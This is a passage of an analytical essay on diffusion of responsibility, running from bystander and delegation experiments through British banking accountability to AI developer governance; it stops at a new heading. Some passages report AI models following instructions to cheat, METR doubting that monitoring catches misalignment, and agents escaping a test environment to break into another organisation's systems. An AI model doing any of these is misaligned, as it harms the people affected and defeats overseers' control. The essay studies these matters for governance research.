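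When nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for the fact that nobody is. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this second-order responsibility. If a conference assigns a paper to a reviewer who never reviews it, the reviewer is responsible for the missing review. If the chair never assigned a reviewer, nobody is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for that absence of responsibility. If the chair falls ill and nobody replaces her, nobody has second-order responsibility either, and the question moves to the next level. Jiang and Naumov prove that when several people each act once, in a fixed order and with full knowledge of what the others have done, someone is always responsible at some level for any harm.

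The idea applies to the managers at the company that owned the Herald of Free Enterprise who could have put someone in charge of safety. They are responsible for not doing so, even if each has an excuse for the ship sailing with its bow doors open.

The proof does not cover most real cultures, because people seldom know everything their predecessors did. If companies ever do harm for which no member is responsible, it is probably in cases like that of the ferry line's successive directors, before the first warning. Once someone with the authority to act on a near miss receives a report of it, they can no longer reasonably believe that nothing is wrong.

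## Does sharing or naming responsibility change what people do?

Someone who learns of a danger may still leave it to a colleague. Thompson predicted that nobody is likely to act when everyone is responsible, while some safety specialists fear that naming one person makes everyone else stop caring. Psychologists and economists have often tested whether sharing responsibility weakens action, mostly on strangers in laboratories. British banks offer several years of experience with the effects of naming the people responsible.

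### Hearing a stranger in trouble

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each student alone in a room to discuss college life over an intercom with other students, whose voices were recordings. One of the recorded students, who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and the intercom cut him off after about two minutes. Some participants believed that only they could hear him, and others believed that one or four other people could hear him too. They had no way of knowing what the other listeners were doing.

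| Listeners, including the student | Students tested | Reported the seizure before the cut-off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports it by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for the victim's chance of getting help. If each of *n* listeners has a probability *p* of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With five listeners, this is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84 per cent. Each student was much less likely to act when others were listening, but the victim's chance of getting help by the cut-off was almost the same.

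The victim did lose time when more people were listening. He had about an even chance of getting help within 45 seconds from a single listener, and no chance from a group of five. A delay that long could be fatal on a ship taking in water.

The formula also assumes that the listeners decide independently, as people in separate rooms do. Colleagues in a careless company share the habits that lead them to ignore a danger, so the chance that someone acts may be little higher with five of them than with one.

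Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to help. Students who believed that others were listening said this had not affected what they did, but the helping rates show that it had.

### Emergencies in plain view

Later research supports the basic finding. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, reviewed many studies in which people were less likely to help when others were present. But the effect depends on the emergency. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment, led by Fischer, in which participants could help a woman when a man became violent. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those who were alone went to help, against 6 per cent of those with someone beside them. When he was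 large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. People probably hesitate less, and look to others less, when the danger is obvious.

Evidence from real conflicts in public places is more hopeful. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed security camera footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9 per cent of them, and the odds of someone doing so rose by about 10 per cent with each additional bystander.

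These results are compatible with Darley and Latané's. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most individuals did nothing. The footage shows that somebody in a crowd will usually act, at least when everyone can see the trouble, but not how many of those who did nothing would have acted if they had been alone.

A gradual decline in safety is usually harder to see than a street fight. A skipped check on a ship's doors looks harmless, especially after hundreds of safe sailings, so it is more like the case of the skinny man than that of the brute. If the same pattern holds in companies, people will be most inclined to leave a problem to others while it still looks minor and is cheapest to fix.

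### When one bad choice is enough

In many organisational decisions, a single careless act can do harm however careful everyone else is, whereas one person was enough to get help for the student with the seizure. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied such a choice with 252 people in Bonn, most of them students. Alone, 124 of them decided whether to take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or to take nothing and let it live. The other 128 decided in groups of eight. Each member who chose the money received €10, but if even one did so, eight mice died. The mice were left over from research laboratories, which would normally have killed them all, but participants learned this only afterwards.

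Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups, and every group lost all its mice. Group members were more likely to take the money if they thought somebody else would take it anyway.

The loss of every mouse is weaker evidence about human behaviour than it appears, because the rules let any one member of a group cause the deaths. If people in groups had been exactly as kind as people deciding alone, each would have spared the mice with a probability of 0.54, and all eight members would have done so in fewer than one in a hundred groups (0.54^8). Sharing the decision made people behave somewhat worse, but most of the damage came from the rule. A company with such a rule would be in danger even if sharing decisions did not make people behave worse.

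Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 481 people and a charity for children with cancer. Each person could keep €10 or leave a larger donation intact. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept the €10, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone.

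In another version, the eight members chose in turn and knew what earlier members had done. Overall, 72 per cent took the money. Once one member had taken it, the donation was lost, and about 95 per cent of those who chose later took it too.

A captain who joins a fleet where nobody checks the doors may feel like one of these late choosers, but he has less excuse because his own check would still protect his ship, whatever the other captains do. Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, later said that if he had refused to go along with the company's practices, it would have found another finance chief. He added that this did not excuse him, and Thompson takes the same view of the argument.

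### Handing the decision to someone else

People in organisations can also avoid a decision by giving it to somebody else. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether this shifts the blame too. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave one player, the decider, 20 points to divide. An equal split gave everyone 5. An unequal split gave the decider and a second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. The decider could choose the split or make the second player choose it. In the main version, with 144 participants, one of the other two players could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

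Deciders who chose the unequal split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the second player chose that split, the deciders lost only 1.31 points, while the second player lost 3.96. When people could punish, 56 per cent of deciders delegated, compared with 17 per cent when punishment was not possible.

In another version, the decider could choose only between the equal split and delegation. Delegating was then the only way to get the unequal split, but deciders still lost just 1.53 points when the delegate chose it. So players based their punishment mostly on who had made the final choice, even when someone else had deliberately created the opportunity.

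Punishment also made the outcomes fairer. When it became possible, the share of equal splits rose from 35 to 63 per cent in groups without delegation, and from 20 to 61 per cent in groups where deciders could delegate. Each version had only 32 to 36 groups, but the increases are large. They give some support to named-person rules, because people who expected to answer for a choice chose more fairly. They also suggest that such a rule should stop the named person from passing on the responsibility along with the work.

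The second player in this game was free to choose and gained as much as the decider from the unequal split. A subordinate often has less freedom. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, studied how it feels to act on orders. Participants worked in pairs and took turns pressing a key. Each key press either left the partner alone or, for a small payment, harmed them by taking their money or giving them a painful electric shock. In some rounds participants chose freely, and in others an experimenter stood beside them and told them which key to press.

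Each key press also produced a tone after a short delay. People usually perceive this delay as shorter when they move voluntarily than when somebody else causes the movement, so psychologists use the perceived delay as an indirect measure of how much in control people feel. In the main comparison of the first experiment, which covered about 50 people, the average estimate was 370 milliseconds after free choices and 437 after orders. In a second experiment, 20 people rated how responsible they had felt, and the average was 87 per cent when they chose freely and 35 per cent when they followed orders.

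The people giving the orders may not feel fully responsible either. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) found that participants acting as commanders also had a reduced sense of agency. A chain of command could therefore leave both a manager and a seaman feeling that the act was not quite theirs. This would excuse neither of them, since both could have known what they were doing and had a reasonable alternative. The experiments measured how people felt when they obeyed and did not test how often they would refuse.

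*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who delegate. In one task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. They could also instruct another person to report the rolls for them. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. AI models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But the comparison shows how much subordinates who are willing to refuse can protect an organisation.

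Vague instructions also made it easier to ask for dishonesty. In the first experiment, with 597 people, about 95 per cent were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple computer program. About 75 per cent asked for honest reports when they had to specify the number to report for each roll, but only about 15 per cent did when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

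The last figure is based on a strict standard, which counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy as dishonest, but Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the size of the false reports. A director who demands punctual departures without saying which checks to skip is doing something similar to turning that dial. She may find this easier than ordering a captain to sail with the doors open, and the captain has no explicit order to refuse.

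### From strangers to colleagues

Most of these participants were strangers who met once, had equal rank and had no duties to one another beyond ordinary decency. Companies differ in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effects. Colleagues can ask each other who is dealing with a problem, which Darley and Latané's students could not. They also meet again, so someone who always leaves problems to others may get a bad reputation. But a student who reported the seizure risked only embarrassment, while an employee who reports a manager's mistake may risk her job.

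Superiors can also overrule people who speak up, which the bystander experiments did not study. Columbia's engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers turned them down, so having more people willing to speak up would not necessarily have helped. Diffusion of responsibility better explains the case of the Herald's owners, where any of several directors could have asked who was in charge of safety.

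The experiments therefore support a fairly narrow version of Thompson's prediction. When several people could deal with a problem equally well and none knows what the others are doing, each is less likely to act, and help tends to come later. The experiments did not test the arrangement in INSAG-4, which assigns different duties to directors, managers and staff. Darley and Latané also did not make any one student answerable for the victim's safety, so their results cannot show how much naming someone would have helped.

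### What British bankers report

The parliamentary commission behind the Senior Managers Regime wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere." The Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates banks and insurers, later examined the regime's results in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). It surveyed a sample of 140 firms and individual senior managers, interviewed practitioners and questioned its own supervisors.

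About 95 per cent of the firms thought the regime had improved individual behaviour, and 94 per cent of the senior managers who responded reported positive changes. Nearly all the firms had built the regime into their internal practices to some extent. Most of the people consulted thought that individual accountability and the board's collective responsibility supported each other. This is some evidence against the fear that naming one person makes the others stop caring.

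Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, asks whether this optimism is premature, since the survey covered less than a tenth of about 1,500 institutions. This is a minor weakness, because a well-chosen sample of that size can be informative. A larger problem is that managers were assessing their own and their colleagues' conduct in a survey run by the body that supervises them. Even without that pressure, people can misjudge what influences them, as Darley and Latané's students did.

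There is less evidence about what firms did. Banks were cutting executives' pay after things went wrong, but the Prudential Regulation Authority could not tell whether the regime had made these cuts larger or more frequent, because it had also introduced new rules on pay. It also had few foreign comparisons, since Britain was among the first countries to adopt such a system. The proportion of managers who noticed better behaviour does not measure how many risky loans a bank made or how many customers it misled.

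Penalties have been rare. Between March 2016 and September 2020, the Financial Conduct Authority, which also enforces the regime, opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The article compares these numbers with almost 50,000 regulated firms, but about 48,000 of those had come under the regime only in December 2019. The fine on TSB's former chief information officer came after the period covered.

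A small number of fines could mean that managers were careful because they feared punishment, or that they had little to fear. The Prudential Regulation Authority regards the regime mainly as a supervisory tool that lets its staff ask a particular person about a risk before anything goes wrong. If naming works that way, a count of fines would not measure its benefits.

Comparing misconduct at firms that joined the regime at different times would give stronger evidence than managers' opinions. The regime covered banks from March 2016, insurers fully from December 2018 and most other financial firms from December 2019. If naming people reduces misconduct, misconduct should have fallen at banks first. The comparison would still be imperfect, because insurers already had a similar scheme and banks faced other reforms after the financial crisis.

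Even a clear fall in financial misconduct would not show that naming a director prevents shipwrecks. A researcher could ask crews how committed their managers are to safety and compare the answers with accident records, but would need answers from before the accidents, since an accident may lower a crew's opinion of its managers. A link between committed managers and fewer accidents would also not show whether naming a manager makes her more committed.

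### The feared costs of personal liability

Critics of personal liability fear that it will deter good candidates, and before the regime began, some people expected it to discourage outsiders from taking senior jobs in finance. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that this early worry had faded as people became familiar with the rules. However, some of those it consulted worried that cautious firms would choose new managers who resembled the old ones, because regulators seemed likely to approve such candidates. That would be bad for safety culture, since a newcomer from another company may be the first to notice a bad habit. The regulator recommended collecting better data on the diversity of senior managers, so this concern was still largely untested.

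Another fear is that people who may be punished will hide problems, as aviation staff may do when their reports are not protected. The regime requires firms to notify regulators of certain kinds of misconduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that firms made only limited use of these notifications. There may have been little to report, or firms may have been unsure what counted as misconduct or reluctant to damage a colleague's career. The regulator did not treat the low numbers as a good sign, and proposed to look at clarifying what it expected firms to report.

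The regime's clearest drawback so far is its administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) credited the regime with a key role in improving standards and accountability, but acknowledged its costs and the friction it caused, and proposed to reduce the burden on firms while keeping standards high. Regulators had already begun to decide more quickly whether to approve new senior managers, which should make the posts easier to fill without weakening anyone's duties. It is harder to judge which other requirements the British government can safely relax, because the surveys asked whether the regime as a whole had improved behaviour, and a bank's statements of responsibilities may matter much more than the rest of its paperwork.

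## What laws and AI developers now assign, and to whom

British banks have had to name accountable senior managers since 2016. AI developers face no equivalent rule in the European Union, California or New York, although all three have passed laws on how developers of the most powerful models manage risk. The problem of many hands also arises in AI development. Different people choose a model's training data, test it, build its safeguards and set its release date, and small faults by several of them could add up to serious harm.

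### The European Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) divides responsibility in more detail than either state's law. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models can do many different tasks, and the chapter covers those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could harm the public on a large scale. Developers must obey the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but they don't have to sign the Code. They can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

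Companies that sign the Code commit to defining responsibilities for systemic risk at every level, from the board and executives to the operational teams, and for any internal or external auditors. The Code lists four responsibilities and describes one way of assigning them that meets this commitment.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or an independent body | Risk committee |
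| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the work that creates the risks | Head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with this work and checking it, including by assessing risks | At least one executive who does not run that work | Chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A suitable person or committee, supported by auditors | Head of internal audit |

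Because the head of research is responsible for the risks her research creates, she cannot treat safety as the risk officer's problem. This partly addresses the worry that everyone else will stop caring about safety once a company appoints someone to handle it. The executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development, which rules out the kind of conflict Linda Ham faced at NASA.

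The Code also requires boards to make sure that people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. But the commitment does not give the monitoring executive the power to stop a release. The chief executive could still release a model after a chief risk officer had done everything the Code expects and clearly warned against it.

This is not quite a named-person rule, because a committee can hold the oversight role, several executives can share ownership of the risks, and the commitments bind the company, not the executives personally. Even so, a company that follows the Code will find it much easier than the Herald's owners did to say whose job it was to ask about a danger.

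### Culture in the Code

Signatories also commit to "promote a healthy risk culture". The Code gives seven examples of what this looks like:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can question decisions about risk.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias.
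- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers every year of its policy on protecting whistleblowers.
- It does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

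These examples resemble the tangible signs of safety culture in INSAG-4. The surveys and the use of reporting channels are the most useful, because a company can't produce them just by writing a better policy. A company could also point to other evidence.

The Code assigns the duty to promote this culture to the signatory, which is the company as a whole. It describes who would be suitable to hold each of the four responsibilities for risk, but not who would be suitable to hold responsibility for culture. It could have done so, as British banking rules already made particular senior managers responsible for a bank's culture. A developer may still choose to name someone, but if it doesn't, each executive can wait for another to bring up the survey results.

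The Code's rules on serious incidents leave a similar gap, because they do not explicitly require a company to report organisational causes such as a rushed deadline or a warning that a manager ignored. The company must describe the chain of events, which could include such causes, but its root cause analysis need only cover the model's outputs, the inputs it received and any failure of the safeguards. A report on the Columbia accident that met only an equivalent minimum might have explained the foam in detail but said little about NASA as an organisation.

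### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which means a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

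Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that the company carries out the rest. The law does not specify which practices would be adequate or require companies to make any senior person responsible. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment.

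New York came closer to naming people. The original version of its RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required each large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had agreed with the legislature to bring the act into line with California's. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

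The amended New York State Senate bill (2026) no longer mentions senior personnel. Instead, a large developer must give the state the names of a point of contact and two alternates to receive inquiries from officials, but it need not name the executive who answers for safety. If the developer is privately held, it must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Senior people with responsibility | Culture |
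|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Executives who own and monitor risks, and a board committee | Companies must promote a healthy risk culture |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None | No requirement |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | Repealed in March 2026 | "Senior personnel" responsible for compliance | No requirement |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None, only contacts for inquiries | No requirement |

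The "senior personnel" requirement that New York dropped was limited. The term could have meant a group of people, the act gave them no particular powers, and the company would have paid any fines. They would have answered for compliance with the act, which is narrower than answering for safety. Still, every large developer would have had to decide who they were.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which notes that Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, defends the states' emphasis on transparency, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to keep particular safety tests out of a statute, but a weak reason not to require a responsible executive, because that requirement would not go out of date when the models improved.

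Both states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original act. If a framework gives a safety officer the power to delay a release, a company that ignores her may be breaking the law. Leaving such an officer out avoids that risk, so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to keep the passage on governance short. New York's requirement that companies describe their practices "in detail" may limit how much they can leave out, depending on how strictly officials read it. The attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

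New York's act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If an engineer on the night shift sees the evidence on Friday and her manager reads her message on Monday, the 72 hours could start on either day. The Herald trial raised a similar question about whose mind counted as the company's. A company could avoid most of this problem by naming someone to receive such messages at any hour.

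The act also lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for any harm. That seems fair when a criminal has misused a model. But a developer, its supplier and its customer could each make the same argument about the other two.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House, called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

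The companies that signed the accord promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name someone to oversee it. The accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

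Individual leaders signed the accord, but these duties fall on companies and committees. A chief executive who publicly signs such a promise takes on some personal responsibility for keeping it, at least morally. It would be hard to establish what the promise required, because "robust" has no agreed meaning here.

Auditors can find a weakness without being able to make anyone fix it. Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, made this point about outside testing of models in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). She said that testers also need measurement standards, mandatory repairs and a "clear allocation of responsibilities", or their work may become "a checkbox exercise". The Nimrod safety case supports her point, because QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without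 reading the reports.

### What developers promise in their own frameworks

After the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, twelve developers published frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It supports each of the 780 scores with reasons and quotations from the framework.

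Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scored highest overall, at 34 per cent. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The last column below shows what a company could score by matching the strongest commitment any of the twelve made on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
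| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance is the area where companies' typical promises fall furthest short of what some companies have shown they can promise. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while parts of risk analysis need methods that researchers are still developing. The lack of established methods may excuse a company that cannot yet estimate the chance of losing control of a model, but it does not excuse failing to decide who may stop a release.

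The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic described a similar post in detail, and it scored 75 per cent. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned a related role and scored 25 per cent each. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture.

Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final say or a veto over important steps such as pausing development. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" here. Under several frameworks, companies measured their own risk against competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry without any company noticing that it had become careless. A similar comparison helped the defendants in the Herald trial, because much of the trade had overlooked the same danger.

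No company scored as high as 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. An AI executive whose company has promised only to keep risks "acceptable" has no defined limit to meet, or to cite in her defence if she has to answer for the risk. A British military duty holder, by contrast, can point to published limits on the annual chance of death and show that the flying she was responsible for stayed within them.

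These scores cover only the developers' written frameworks. A company might have an excellent risk officer whom its framework doesn't mention, or a good framework that nobody follows, like the Nimrod project's safety plan. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that they scored only whether a commitment was present, regardless of its quality, and that scoring involved judgment. Developers have also had a year to revise their frameworks since the evaluation appeared in December 2025.

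The scoring criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at one organisation, SaferAI, wrote both papers. A low score therefore partly measures how far a company departs from SaferAI's idea of good practice, though that idea borrows heavily from older industries.

In Campos and colleagues' scheme, each risk has an owner, one person responsible for managing it. The board oversees senior managers' decisions about risk, and an independent audit function can challenge them. Campos and colleagues would ideally have regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, as the American aviation authority does for catastrophic aircraft failures. Until regulators do, companies decide this themselves, often implicitly, through the safeguards they choose.

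Campos and colleagues treat culture differently from individual risks, saying that the "tone at the top" drives it. This agrees with INSAG-4 and with the Columbia investigators, who held that leaders create culture. The claim is probably true, but it identifies a group of leaders rather than a single person. If a head of research and a chief executive set different tones, employees will have to guess which to follow when a release is late.

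### Evidence from 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job.

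These accounts do not show who is right. A company may reasonably protect secrets, even from people it works with, and employees can break a sensible rule for good reasons. But a company can also use a rule about information to remove people whose warnings it dislikes. To judge, an outsider would need to know what the researchers disclosed, what their jobs allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material.

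The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who cannot see the evidence may become more cautious about speaking up. The anonymous surveys that the EU Code suggests could show whether this has happened, but only if the company asked the same questions before October.

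The Code's example about retaliation concerns people who give information to "competent authorities". METR is not a public authority, so the example would not clearly cover an employee who spoke to it. As developers rely more on outside evaluators, their staff will need to know in advance what they may tell those evaluators.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend, a problem known as misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's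 methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A study of published frameworks cannot find this kind of weakness, which appeared at the developer whose framework had scored highest. This does not show that Anthropic is less careful than its competitors, since METR's review covered only one company's report. A developer that shows an outside reviewer its unpublished evidence also gives that reviewer more chances to find faults.

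If METR is right about why the risk was low, that reason will become less reassuring as models become more capable, and someone at the company will have to notice when it no longer holds.

### The comparison with NASA and Boeing

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are likely to miss such a moment. It extends Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept a known fault, and compares AI companies with the organisations behind the loss of Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. It also describes four ways careful organisations drift into danger.

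Pressure to produce reverses the burden of proof. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make its booster seals fail. Like Columbia's engineers years later, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think that competition between AI companies, and between the United States and China, puts researchers who urge caution in a similar position.

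Safe flights gave NASA false assurance before both shuttle accidents. An AI developer can make the same mistake by treating one model's good test results and uneventful release as grounds for releasing a more capable model, since neither shows how the new model will behave.

An organisation's structure can keep information from the people who need it. At Three Mile Island, operators had learned to handle minor faults without reporting or analysing them, and could not tell what was happening when a valve stuck open. In an AI company, safety researchers, product teams and leaders may each know different things about a model, and a worrying test result may never reach the person who decides whether to release the model.

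Independent oversight can also weaken. Boeing employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers. AI developers mostly write, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to constrain them.

The cases show how competent people can come to accept a danger, but not how often they do. Barkett and colleagues chose organisations that had already failed, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Other organisations may have faced the same pressures without a disaster. The researchers acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun", since the process usually becomes visible only after an accident.

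Some of the differences favour AI developers. They employ large safety teams, and many of their leaders discuss catastrophic risk in public, which NASA and Boeing did much less at a comparable stage. Other differences put AI developers at a disadvantage. An engineer can measure the erosion of a seal, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or a quirk. Some warnings are clearer. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another organisation's systems.

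The paper proposes a way to tell whether a company that changes its safety policy is learning or drifting. If it is learning, the changes should follow new information about safety, whereas if it is drifting, they should follow competitors' releases and make the wording more permissive. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. This fits drift, but nobody has yet tested it by comparing the dates of the revisions with those of rival releases.

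The most important claim about responsibility is that drift "does not require villains". If everyone sincerely believes that a release is safe, it will be hard to blame them afterwards, for the same reason that ignorance protected the ferry company's officers. Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules or accountability mechanisms will be enough on their own. They recommend that companies answer objections in writing and let safety staff delay or halt a release without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship. These changes would shift power and also make it easier to identify who had dismissed a warning.

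### Personal liability for AI executives

Some people want the law to hold executives personally accountable. Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a hair-growth supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, argues for this in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026). He says companies treat fines as an expense, while their leaders can make billions from decisions for which they personally risk nothing.

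Tsetis would hold executives liable for some failures but not all. They would be liable if they released a system they knew posed serious risks, underfunded their safety teams or ignored those teams' warnings, or hid problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. His proposal is milder than the American food and drug law applied in the Park case, which does not require knowledge of wrongdoing.

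Tsetis considers the objection that liability would stifle innovation. He replies that being liable made him look for risks that were on no checklist and helped to earn customers' trust. This is one founder's experience in a successful supplement business, and supplements are much easier to understand than AI models. His view still deserves some weight because he has money in companies that the rule would affect. Evidence from British banks is also mildly encouraging, since early fears that personal accountability would put people off senior jobs had faded by 2020.

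It is harder to decide what executives must know to be liable. Tsetis expects liability to make leaders want bad news early. But if liability depends on knowledge, a leader who never receives a warning is safer than one who does, and some would arrange to receive fewer. A knowledge requirement could also excuse executives who honestly believe that nothing is wrong, which Barkett and colleagues' account suggests can happen in an organisation that has drifted. Park's standard would hold those executives liable, but it could also punish someone who had been careful.

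The test in British banking lies between the two. Under it, an executive would be liable for failing to take reasonable steps, such as checking that the safety team's warnings reached her, even if she did not know of the particular danger. A regulator applying this test to AI would first have to decide what a competent executive does, and would find little help in most developers' frameworks.

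## Dividing the duties inside an AI developer

An AI developer can already write down who has which duties, without waiting for a regulator to decide what a competent executive does. A hypothetical case can show what the list has to cover.

### Three weeks of tests in one

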